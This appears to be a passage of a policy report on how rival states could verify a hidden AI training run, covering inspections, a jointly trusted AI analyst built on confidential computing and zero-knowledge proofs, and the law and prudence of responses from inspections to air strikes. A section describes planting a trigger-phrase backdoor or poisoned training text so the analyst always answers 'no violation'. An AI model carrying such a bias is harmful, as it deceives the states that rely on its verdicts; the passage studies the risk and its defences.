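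It also matters who sends the inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, a project published by Uppsala University, studied 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms-control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties almost always inspect each other (58 of 61 arrangements). International bodies account for only 21% of arrangements overall, but for 9 of the 13 that provide for challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. Thirteen is a small sample, and the data cover the terms of agreements, not how well the inspections worked. Even so, the pattern fits this case, because state B would have good reason to treat inspectors from A as spies.

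### When there is little to find

State B might split a 40,000-chip training run across many data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state evading a ban on large training runs would probably do this, and they give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. An inspector who visited one of eight such sites might see nothing unusual. B could also hide the run inside a large, lawful data centre by training at night on chips that serve a chatbot during the day. An AI analyst might be most useful in these cases, because it could notice a faint pattern across many sites and months. But state A would also be least likely in these cases to find a separate exhibit to show C.

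Evidence of computing is also easy to destroy. Syria spent weeks clearing al-Kibar, and inspectors still found uranium particles. B could delete a model and its logs well within 12 hours. Inspectors would then find 40,000 chips with no record of their use, which would be suspicious but would not show what the chips had computed. The agreement could require every site to deposit a daily fingerprint of its logs with a third party, so that B could not later replace the logs with invented ones. B could still delete the logs, or leave the illegal run out of them from the start.

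A precise request may also expose state A's source. Suppose A asks inspectors to go straight to the third hall of the building because the engineer whose communications it intercepted mentioned that hall. If only a dozen people know what happens there, B has a short list of suspects. A could hide its interest by requesting inspections of four other sites as well, but this would burden places it does not suspect and might make its accusations look careless. It could wait until commercial images or purchase records give it a public reason to ask, but the run would continue in the meantime. Or it could ask to see the whole building without mentioning the hall, which would protect the engineer but give B more time to clear the hall before the inspectors arrived.

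## Could rival states trust the same AI analyst?

Two rival states could agree in advance to consult an AI analyst that they have built or checked together. It would read each side's secrets without showing them to the other.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how a capable AI model could help two parties who don't trust each other with their data. They would normally need a person whom both trust, but the model could take that person's place if it could not remember or pass on what it read. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data safely. The two agree on a model and a question, and the model examines the company's system but can answer only yes or no.

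For A and B, the procedure might look like this:

1. Before any dispute, they agree on a model, the exact question it will answer and the verdicts it may give. They record a fingerprint of the model's weights, so neither can substitute another version later.
2. When A suspects a site, each state seals its evidence and publishes the fingerprints of its files. A supplies satellite images and intercepts. B supplies the site's power records and computing logs.
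3. The encrypted files enter a guarded building, where the model reads them on hardware that both states have checked.
4. One verdict leaves the building: "violation", "no violation" or "cannot tell".
5. Both states watch the operators cut the power, which erases the data from the machines' working memory.

A choice among three verdicts carries less than two bits of information, so even a rigged model could reveal very little through one answer. But a thousand verdicts could encode the name and telephone number of the engineer whose messages A intercepted, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of questions.

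### The tools

The fingerprint in the first two steps is a commitment, the same technique that A could use for sealed predictions.

Confidential computing uses a chip that encrypts a program's memory while the program runs and stops other software, including the owner's operating system, from reading it. The chip also uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program it is running. B sends a new random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that A cannot reuse an old one. B can then confirm that the agreed program is running, if it trusts the chip's manufacturer.

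Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used this method with small language models and private data from up to six parties. Two banks could use it, for example, to learn which kinds of fraud appear on both their secret lists of suspect accounts. The extra checks added less than 0.2% to the running time, apart from about a minute to fingerprint each model. But the models' answers could still reveal secrets. In one task, hostile questions extracted secrets from the unprotected models in 57% to 100% of attempts. Extra training and a second model that screened the answers cut this to about 1%.

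A zero-knowledge proof can show, without relying on a trusted chip, that a stated model produced a stated output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the operator rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations, then shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers. Much of the work is checking long sums. The checker sends a series of random challenges, and each one halves the number of remaining terms. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a cheating operator would almost certainly fail one of them.

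Anyone can check the finished proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving a single pass through about 2,000 tokens of text takes more than 13 minutes. The model makes a new pass for each token of its answer, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list speeds of 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but for models with fewer than 300 million weights. One company's blog post, which was not peer reviewed, claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights.

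One method is faster than a full zero-knowledge proof but exposes some of the model's internal values. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares the two on a 7-billion-weight model, where the full proof took 388 seconds and the new method took milliseconds. Exposing those values may be acceptable for a commercial chatbot, but values computed from an intercept might reveal something about the intercept.

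Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a small, secured cluster of computers that may take in a lot of data but release only a little. To control what leaves, the state under inspection restricts the cluster's communications, checks that nobody carries out a storage device and may need to enclose the room in metal to block radio waves. The inspecting state supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results.

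A joint analyst would need a different arrangement, because A and B both have secrets to protect and both could gain from a false verdict. Each could bring its own chips and run the same model on the same files, with guards from both states at the door. A verdict would count only if both sets of chips produced it. The same model can give slightly different outputs on different chips, so the states would also have to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

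### What a valid verdict proves

If all this works, A, B and C know that the agreed model gave this verdict on files with these fingerprints. That would remove some of C's suspicions, because A could no longer run its own system fifty times and report the highest figure. A could also use its intercepts without showing them to B.

The procedure would ease the problem of secret sources but would not make the model's reasoning any easier to understand. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors because all parties can examine it byte by byte and prove that it does its job. That holds for the program that opens the files and restricts the answer, but both states could read every one of the model's weights and still not know why it answered "violation".

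A valid verdict doesn't show that the files were genuine, that the model judged them correctly, or that nobody trained a hidden bias into it.

### Genuine files

Letting the other side see the evidence is a good defence against forgery, and sealing the evidence removes it. The IAEA needed only hours to expose the Niger documents as forgeries once it had them. If A gave the joint analyst a forged purchase order with the wrong date, nobody in B could point out the error.

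For images, A and B could use cameras that both have inspected and that digitally sign each picture. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) mentions a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

B could also invent its computing logs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre. When A asked about a record, B would have to produce data that matched the fingerprint. A would need to check only a random sample. If B had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device would not directly expose a secret calculation whose results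 stayed in the building, or help at a site B had never declared.

Neither remedy covers A's intercepts, but the agreement could let a neutral expert open the sealed files after a verdict of "violation". She could look for mistakes like those in the forged Niger documents. Because the files would already be sealed, A could not replace a bad forgery with a better one before she examined them.

### A correct judgment

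A and B could test the joint analyst on staged cases. Each would carry out some large training runs and some innocent work at its own sites, seal a record of which was which, and then compare it with the model's verdicts. Both would have reason to set difficult cases, since each fears a missed violation by the other and a false accusation against itself. But large runs are expensive, and each state would learn which disguises worked.

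Access to the model creates a similar problem. B will not trust weights that it cannot examine, but if it had its own copy, it could test forged evidence on it. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make such attacks easier to prepare. The states could keep the only copy in the guarded building and let experts from both sides study it there, although this would slow honest checking as well as attempts to prepare forgeries.

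### A hidden bias

A developer could train a model to answer "no violation" whenever it reads a certain phrase. A phrase of 20 random letters would have more than 10²⁸ possibilities, so staged tests would almost certainly miss it. Sealed evidence makes this trick easier to use. If B had planted the trigger phrase in the model, B could also put the phrase in its own computing logs, where nobody from A would see it. For a related problem, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a device could rewrite incoming text while keeping its meaning. This might destroy the phrase, but it might also distort the evidence, and they leave the idea to future research.

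Joint training would make a hidden bias harder to plant. A and B would agree on the training text, fingerprint it and shuffle it using random numbers that neither controls. To produce each random number, A and B would each seal a number of their own, then open both and add them together. Scher and Thiergart describe how a checker could later re-run parts of the training and compare the resulting weights with the fingerprint. Proving every step cryptographically would take far more computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a limited form of retraining takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

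These checks show that the training followed the agreed procedure, but one state could have inserted poisoned documents into the agreed training text. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that cooperation gives rivals a chance to place back doors in what they develop together.

A and B could instead supply one model each and accept an accusation only if both models flagged a violation. A bias that A had planted against B would then not be enough to produce an accepted accusation. But B would be tempted to build a model that hardly ever flagged B. Suppose B's model flags 20% of B's real violations and 1% of innocent cases. If it flags the site, the sceptical minister's belief that B is guilty rises from 10% to 69%. If it doesn't, his belief falls only to 8%. A flag from B's model would therefore be strong evidence of guilt but rare, and the absence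 of one would be weak evidence of innocence. The two models might also share errors, as models from different companies often do.

### What warhead inspectors learned about trust

Nuclear inspectors have faced a simpler version of this problem. Radiation measurements can show whether an object is a real warhead, but they also reveal its design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a closed box containing a detector and a small computer that shows only a green or red light. The warhead's owner worries that the box will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that it will show green whatever it measures.

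The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into service. Britain and Norway later designed and built one together. In decades of talks, Washington and Moscow never found a chip design they both trusted, because each feared that the other had hidden something in it. Researchers at Princeton tried to avoid this problem by building an information barrier around a type of processor from the 1970s, when nobody had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose, but a large language model could not run on such a simple processor.

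In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge inspection that could work without electronic detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a neutron detector. The owner secretly preloads the detector with 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. Every detector around the warhead should end at the same total, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake that added only 250 counts would bring the total to 950.

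The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a warhead known to be genuine and randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on each object. An owner who cheats would have a 50% chance of going undetected in one test and less than a 0.1% chance of going undetected in ten. A team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated the method on metal cubes instead of warheads.

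Cankaya and colleagues avoid shared electronics in a similar way. Their device would use passive splitters, optical parts that divide the light in a fibre without processing it, so each state could read the same signal on its own computer. This solves the problem of copying data fairly, but the joint analyst still has to run on somebody's chips. There is also no equivalent of the genuine warhead, because no state has a known hidden training run to compare with B's site.

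### How close is a working system?

Scher and Thiergart come closest to proposing a joint analyst. Their "evaluations bot" is an AI system that countries would design together to test each other's AI models. It could attack a model in different ways, as a human tester would, but report only a result that reveals nothing sensitive. In November 2024 they rated AI work of this kind as moderately feasible within one to four years, and a data centre that both sides trust within one to six. They cautioned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy. The bot's task would still be easier than the joint analyst's, because it could experiment on the model directly instead of inferring a hidden run from indirect signs.

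Some parts of a shared AI analyst have worked in public trials. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a pilot in which the participants inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private. In 2026, Duddu and He went further and had a language model read private data, but their models had only 7 to 9 billion weights. They also assumed that the chip maker was honest and did not address side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a chip takes or how much power it uses.

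States could not make those assumptions about each other. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial AI, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD.

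The hardware for a joint analyst would not cost much. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 per chip. A joint analyst needs only one cluster, and 100 chips at that price would cost $3 million. Most of the expense would probably come from checking the chips and guarding the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their traffic device in a few months, though it was still a design in June 2026.

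*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a data centre verified by both sides is possible within a few years, with serious effort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, still lists secure chips and trusted computing infrastructure as research targets. A system fit to handle state secrets is therefore unlikely to be ready for a dispute that begins soon.

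### Would the states agree to use it?

State A's intelligence agencies would have to give their best secrets to a machine that state B helped to build. In 2021 the United States withheld much of its raw intelligence on Russia even from allies. State A could leave out its most sensitive intercepts, but the verdict would rest on weaker evidence. Even a one-word verdict could expose a source. If state B had submitted flawless false logs and the answer was still "violation", it would know that state A had evidence contradicting them and would start looking for the leak.

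If B is innocent, it might welcome a way to clear itself without admitting foreign inspectors to the site. But it would also be allowing others to accuse it based on a model's output, without reasons it could rebut. If B is guilty, it would probably refuse to take part unless it expected to fool the model. The states would need to agree on the rules, including what happens if one withholds its files, before either had a particular site in mind.

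State C may have nobody who can inspect a chip or a training record. It can check a fingerprint or a zero-knowledge proof on its own computer, but it still needs someone to assure it that the software is sound and the model suitable. The choice of experts is political too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong objects that judgments about the danger of an American model rest mainly on standards from American institutions. C might also distrust standards that A and B wrote together, because two leading AI powers could have a common interest in holding others back. It could appoint experts from several countries to watch the training and the tests, but it would then be relying on them.

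A and B could avoid much of this by asking a narrower question. Shumailov and colleagues found that an older Google model was right only 35% of the time when it checked solutions to a colouring puzzle, but was better at writing a program to check them. A and B could likewise use an ordinary program to add up the chip-hours in B's logs and compare the logs with fingerprints taken at the time. Experts from both states could read every line of the program. If the lawful jobs left too few chip-hours for an illegal run, B could clear the site of suspicion without revealing what the jobs were, and A would not have to submit any intercepts.

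## Which measures could such a conclusion support, in law and in prudence?

If none of these checks settles the matter and state A still has only its figure of 92%, whether A may lawfully act depends more on the measure it chooses than on the figure.

### Why a hidden training run does not license force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. The legal scholar Vidmar lists two exceptions: a state may defend itself under Article 51, and the Security Council may authorise force under Article 42.

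Self-defence requires an armed attack. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that the International Court of Justice reserves this term for uses of force that are serious in scale and effects. The United States counts any illegal use of force as an armed attack. B's training run would not qualify on either view, because it involves no weapon and destroys nothing. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that even sending a military AI system into another country is not a use of force if the system does no damage there. Some lawyers disagree when armed forces are on foreign soil, but that disagreement does not affect B, whose chips are in its own territory.

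State A might reply that B will use the finished model to attack it. Many scholars accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, though Roscini notes that this is still debated. He finds no legal basis for striking to prevent an attack that is merely possible. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A training run that takes months leaves time to deliberate, and B would still have to decide to attack after it ended.

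A looser test would suit A better. Deeks and colleagues report that some lawyers would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before an attack, particularly against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction. A could argue that this window closes when B finishes its model. But A would still need evidence that B intended to attack, and the AI analyst's conclusion covers only the run. Roscini cites the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who denies that this test is the law.

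Some writers want to widen the right of self-defence if AI becomes better than people at predicting attacks. Roscini discusses a case where a system predicts, from a leader's psychology, past conduct and weapons, that the leader will eventually attack a neighbour. Roscini objects that treating this prediction as grounds for self-defence mistakes a probability for a certainty, since real politics has far more variables than a game of chess. He also argues that even if the prediction were certain, the further off the attack is, the more time the threatened state has to try something other than force.

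The Security Council has more freedom, because it can respond to a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. But a resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so if B were either of them, it could veto any action against itself.

### Measures short of force

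State A can take some measures without proving anything. It can demand an inspection if the agreement gives it that right. It can also stop selling chips to State B if it has never promised to sell them, since a state may be unfriendly without breaking the law.

If A has promised to sell B chips under a trade agreement, it needs a further justification to withhold them. International law lets a state respond to another's breach by suspending some of its own obligations. This is called a countermeasure, and it must be proportionate and must not involve force. According to *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in the online legal reference *International cyber law: interactive toolkit*, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. A may therefore lawfully suspend the trade agreement if B really is hiding a run, but if B is innocent, A has broken the agreement, however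 confident its AI analyst was.

Sabotage is harder to classify. Buchan considers it clear that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it causes physical damage. That would probably cover an attack like Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges. A could instead break into B's network and delete the model without damaging any hardware. But a growing number of states think such an operation can also count as force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Buchan agrees that deleting data can be a use of force, though he would exclude minor cases. A therefore cannot assume that sabotage is a lawful alternative to a strike just because it causes no physical damage.

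### How much proof does self-defence require?

If A did claim self-defence and B took it to the International Court of Justice, A would have to prove that an armed attack had occurred. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, identifies four standards that international courts have used:

- Prima facie evidence merely points towards the claim.
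- A preponderance of evidence makes the claim more likely than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes it substantially more likely than not.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt makes it virtually certain.

Green finds that the Court has never stated which of these standards applies to self-defence, so he infers an answer from the wording of its judgments. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the United States said it had used force to defend El Salvador and other countries against Nicaragua. The Court wanted "convincing evidence" for the facts behind that claim. It also found no "clear evidence" that the United States had exercised the required degree of control over the rebels it supported. Green concludes that the Court was probably applying the clear and convincing standard.

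He reads the Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 the same way. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The Court held that if the evidence was "insufficient" to show that Iran had fired the missile, the United States had not met its burden of proof. It did not say what evidence would have been sufficient. Judge Thomas Buergenthal asked whether the evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond reasonable doubt. Another separate opinion published with the judgment also criticised the Court for not identifying a standard (International Court of Justice, 2003).

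The 2005 Armed Activities judgment, on Uganda's intervention in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made the Court's standard of proof less clear. The Court discussed evidence at length, and some commentators thought it had finally set out its standards. Green disagrees, saying that the Court applied the clear and convincing standard in some parts of the judgment and contradicted it in others.

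Lawyers still dispute how serious the inconsistency is. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) notes that some of the Court's many phrases may be different names for the same few standards. The Court might also have reasons to vary the standard, such as the stage of the case or the rule at issue. Green accepts this flexibility in general but not for self-defence. States decide for themselves when to use force, and he thinks they are less likely to abuse that power if they know what evidence they may later have to produce.

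If the judges accepted the 92% figure, it would arguably meet the clear and convincing standard, but the remaining 8% chance of innocence seems enough for reasonable doubt. However, they would have little reason to accept the figure without known cases to test the system on or an explanation to examine. The figure also concerns a training run, and even perfect proof that the run took place would not prove an armed attack. The Court would also rule far too late to stop a mistaken strike, since it decided Oil Platforms about fifteen years after the attacks in that case.

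### An honest mistake

Suppose A bombs the site and then finds that the chips were running a chatbot. A might say that it acted in good faith on the best system available, but this would probably not excuse it. The *International cyber law: interactive toolkit* points out that mistake of fact is not on the standard list of circumstances that excuse a breach of international law, although a few lawyers would accept it as an excuse.

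The law on mistaken force is less settled than this suggests. Buchan reports that most scholars who have considered the question think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force against the state it harms. They cite the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the pilots used an outdated map. China condemned the attack but did not explicitly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4). Buchan is not convinced, because China said the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not". He thinks states should answer for the force they cause, even unintentionally.

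Two other cases came before the International Court of Justice, but neither settled the point. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of occupying its territory, Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the land was its own, or at least a "reasonable mistake". The Court decided who owned the land but not whether Nigeria had broken Article 2(4). In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misidentifying it as a fighter. Iran argued that a mistake would not make the act any less unlawful. The two countries settled in 1996, before the Court ruled.

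This debate would not help A much, because A would have bombed the building it intended to bomb and been mistaken about whether it had a good reason. The most relevant ruling on that kind of mistake is Oil Platforms, where the Court called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective" and left states no discretion. A's sincere trust in its AI analyst would therefore not satisfy the requirement if the strike was in fact unnecessary.

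### "Because the computer told us to"

A government that goes to war may have to explain itself to its own public, its allies and the Security Council. Deeks and colleagues predict that these audiences will not accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as an explanation.

Deeks and colleagues think a better system could largely solve the problem. Besides reporting that "an anticipated attack is estimated at 90%", it could say that the estimate comes from satellite images of troop movements, stockpiles of weapons and the other state's past behaviour. Leaders could then notice what was missing and add what they knew. Deeks and colleagues cite Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar as an example of how openness helps. That example is weaker than it looks, because few governments had condemned the strike even before American officials published their evidence.

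The proposal also dates from 2018, before language models could write fluent explanations that omit what changed the answer. State A should therefore want more than the system's own list of reasons. It should want a list that it has tested by removing sources to see whether the conclusion changes.

Roscini reaches a similar conclusion about the law. He argues that a system that reports a 90% likelihood of attack would "at a minimum" have to indicate its grounds. Otherwise a government could hardly show that it had met the strict and objective test. He also argues that AI could make the law more demanding, because a state must judge the need for force on all the information reasonably available to it, and AI makes more information available. If A's system had turned up a report that the site ran a chatbot, A could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had read the report.

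Small errors can also build up when one system passes its output to another, as Deeks and colleagues warn. Suppose one system concludes that B has a hidden run, a second that B plans to use the model in an attack, and a third that only a strike would stop it. If each has a 92% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 78%, though A's ministers might see only the 92% reported for each conclusion.

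### A threshold for action

Even where the law allows a measure, A has to decide whether it is wise. Deeks and colleagues suggest weighing the damage from acting unnecessarily against the damage from failing to act. They observe that health officials do this routinely, but they doubt that leaders do it in such detail before a war.

In a simple version, let p be the probability that B is guilty, F the harm of acting against B if it is innocent, and M the harm of missing the violation if B is guilty. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected harm of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is larger than F/(F + M).

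Suppose an unnecessary inspection does 1 unit of harm and a missed violation does 20. With invented but plausible values for the other measures, the thresholds are:

| Measure | Harm if B is innocent (F) | Probability needed (M = 20) | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 0.1 | 0.5% | Lawful |
| Challenge inspection | 1 | 5% | Lawful if the agreement provides for it |
| Sanctions | 5 | 20% | May be unlawful if B is innocent and A had promised to trade |
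| Sabotage | 20 | 50% | May count as force |
| Air strike | 50 | 71% | Unlawful without an armed attack or the Security Council's approval |

The thresholds apply to p, the real probability that B is guilty, which may be far from the system's output. A reported 92% is above every threshold, but in the earlier example of 10,000 sites it could mean a real probability of about 0.6%, which would justify only a letter. Even the much better detector in that example reached only 31%, which would be enough for an inspection or sanctions but not for sabotage.

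The formula also treats acting against a guilty state as harmless and completely effective. A strike would kill people and invite retaliation even if B were guilty. If that harm were 15 units, a successful strike would save a net total of only 5 of the 20 units at stake, and the threshold would rise from 71% to 91%. If the harm exceeded 20 units, no probability would be high enough to justify a strike.

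Passing a threshold shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing. Suppose p really is 92%, the strike has this extra harm of 15 units, and a demand for inspection would stop half of all hidden runs. The expected harm is then 18.4 units if A does nothing, 17.8 if it strikes, and about 9.3 if it demands an inspection. A should therefore demand the inspection, even though the strike passes its threshold.

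### If the feared harm is a catastrophe

Some people think that the wrong AI model could kill everyone, in which case M might be a million units instead of 20. The threshold for an air strike would then fall to about 0.005%. In the earlier example, 0.05% of the 10,000 sites hold hidden runs, so every site would exceed that threshold before A had looked at any evidence, and A would have to bomb them all.

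That absurd result comes partly from holding F at 50. If B has nuclear weapons, bombing it could also cause a catastrophe, whether or not it was guilty. B could apply the same reasoning to A's data centres. If both states followed the formula, each would have grounds to strike first.

The other error is to treat every violation as certain to end in disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The limit is cautious because, according to the treaty's notes, nobody knows what size of run becomes dangerous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times that many calculations. A hidden run just above the limit might therefore produce a model no more dangerous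 than existing ones, although better training methods could make it more capable.

Suppose the catastrophe would do a million units of harm, but this run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. M is then 100, and the threshold for a strike is 33%, even before counting the harm of striking a guilty state. The threshold for an inspection is about 1%. If the run were far larger than any before it, M would be higher, and A would have good reason to demand an inspection on very slight suspicion.

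The requirement of an armed attack applies however large M is. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which A might cite, does not make a training run an armed attack. The Court declined to rule out the use of nuclear weapons when a state's survival was at stake, but Roscini explains that this concerned extreme cases of self-defence.

States will also disagree about F and M, even if they agree about p. A's leaders may fear B's model so much that they set M at 200. If they set F at 50, they need p to be only 20% to justify a strike. C may set M at 20 and F at 80, because its ships and companies would suffer in a war, and its threshold is then 80%. If both put the chance that B is guilty at 60%, A will think a strike justified and C will think it reckless. A better AI analyst would not end that disagreement unless it moved p above 80% or below 20%. C also cannot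 check whether A set M so high because it was afraid or because it wanted an excuse.

### Rules agreed in advance

States could settle part of this argument before they had anyone to accuse. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with those two countries as its first members and others able to join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

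National intelligence agencies would work with police forces to find AI chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, open sources, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The United States and China could also verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely entirely on the other or on a shared agency. An AI analyst could easily supply leads to such a system. If a country broke the rules, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt that country's work on superintelligence.

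The draft's most useful rule for state A prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If inspectors found 40,000 AI chips in an undeclared building, B would be in breach whatever the chips were computing, so A would no longer need to prove that part of its accusation, which nobody can see from outside. The AI analyst's conclusion would also be easier to refute, because inspectors can count chips.

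The design has serious drawbacks. According to the draft itself, inspections could leak secrets, the world would give up some benefits of AI, and the United States would lose its lead. Governments also do not yet have the political will to sign, according to the notes. C might object that two AI powers would be deciding what everyone else may build. China and the United States would both be founding members of the Council, so it would need a way to decide without either one if that state were accused. Under the draft, the coalition would also suppress dangerous projects in countries that refuse to join. Although members can consent to inspections by treaty, the treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter.

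### Sabotage on one's own judgment

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, describes what rivals might do without such a treaty. In what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. The hope is that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from starting such projects.

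A could threaten to sabotage B's training run without a vote or B's permission. It could also rely on secret sources, because it would not have to show its evidence to anyone. If the threat succeeded, there would be no sabotage. If it failed and A carried it out, a spoiled training run would still do far less harm than a war.

But the same features make it poorly suited to an opaque conclusion. In the Cold War, each side threatened to respond to a nuclear attack, which would have been hard to miss. Here, A would be responding to its own estimate of what some chips were computing. If the estimate were wrong, B would learn that complying did not protect it, and would have less reason to continue. B could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

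Rivals could reduce some of these risks by announcing what kind of project they would not tolerate and which responses they would try first. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities. If states can agree on these measures, they could also agree to give a private warning and a chance to admit inspectors before anyone attacks. Even without a treaty, a secret request for an inspection would be a better first use of the AI analyst's conclusion than a cyberattack.

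### When a powerful state does not wait to persuade

A strong state may decide it can act without convincing anyone. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The public evidence beforehand was strong on some points and weak on others. The IAEA had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

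Whether Iran was building a bomb was much less clear. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that the intelligence agencies believed Iran was not building one. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons, but Israel published little that outsiders could use to check this. Grossi, the IAEA's head, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Inspectors had weighed the uranium, but the claim about weapons was an inference about what Iran meant to do with it.

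The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Under the usual reading of Article 51, a nuclear programme is not an armed attack, although Israel could also cite the missiles Iran fired at it in 2024.

The United States kept its main allies despite the lack of public proof. Britain, France and Germany even triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran that September. The greater loss was knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors could count it before the strikes, but Iran has since shut them out of most sites, and they have lost track of it. Further strikes in 2026 did not solve that problem. Better evidence might not have prevented this, because Iran would have had reason to shut out inspectors after any bombing, however strong the case for it.

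State A could likewise destroy B's building without C's support, but it would find it harder to stop B from starting again. B could keep a copy of its half-trained model elsewhere and buy new chips from C's companies. To prevent that, A would need C to join an embargo and B to admit inspectors, and B would be much less likely to admit them after the strike.
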